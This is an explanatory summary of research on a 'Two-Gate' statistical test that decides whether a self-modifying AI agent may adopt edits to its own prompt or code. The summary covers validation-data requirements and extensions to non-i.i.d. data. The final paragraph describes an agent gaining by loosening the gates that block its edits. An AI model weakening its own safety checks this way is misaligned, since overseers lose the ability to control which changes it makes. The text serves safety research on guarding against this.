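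A proposed "Two-Gate" test determines whether the agent may adopt each edit. Before seeing the validation data, the developer fixes a family of rules with a limited VC dimension. The developer then calculates a margin ε such that, with high probability, every rule in the family has a validation error within ε of its true error. The agent may adopt an edit only if the new rule is in the family and its validation error is at least 2ε + τ lower than the old rule's, where τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The old rule's true error can be at most ε below its validation error, and the new rule's can be at most ε above, so the true error falls by at least τ.

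Because the margin covers the whole family at once, the agent can reuse the same validation data for any number of edits without dividing the failure probability among them.

The amount of data required grows with the size of the family. Suppose the agent may change only its own prompt, which has 1,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, so there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. A union bound with Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 2.3 million independent validation cases for ε = 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Even with that much data, the agent can adopt an edit only if it lowers the error by more than 10 points, so an agent with a 10% error rate could never improve. Repeated runs of a few scenarios would not supply the 2.3 million cases, because runs of the same scenario are correlated, which is also why 1,000 runs of 25 scenarios count as only 79 independent ones.

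Wang and colleagues use the i.i.d. assumption only to show that validation and training errors stay close to true errors throughout the family. They expect that a limit on the family would remain useful for other kinds of data, but the rest of the proof would have to change. For data that an agent collects as it acts, or that come from a changing distribution, they list several possible replacements:

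- martingale bounds
- online-to-batch conversion, which turns a guarantee for a sequence of policies into one for a single policy
- importance weights or other corrections for distribution shift
- reusable holdout methods, which limit how much each test reveals about the validation data
- explicit limits on mixing time and drift

They don't carry out any of these extensions, and they describe their theorems as a baseline rather than a direct guarantee for agents in use. Real agents may also change their code, tools and memory together, and then the limit has to cover every combination of edits. Computing such a limit is an open problem.

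The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot weaken the gates. An agent that chooses edits for their immediate benefit may gain by loosening the rule that blocks them. A second gate could protect the first, but it would need protection too. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every edit to the gates to preserve the same limit, but they do not claim to have solved the problem.
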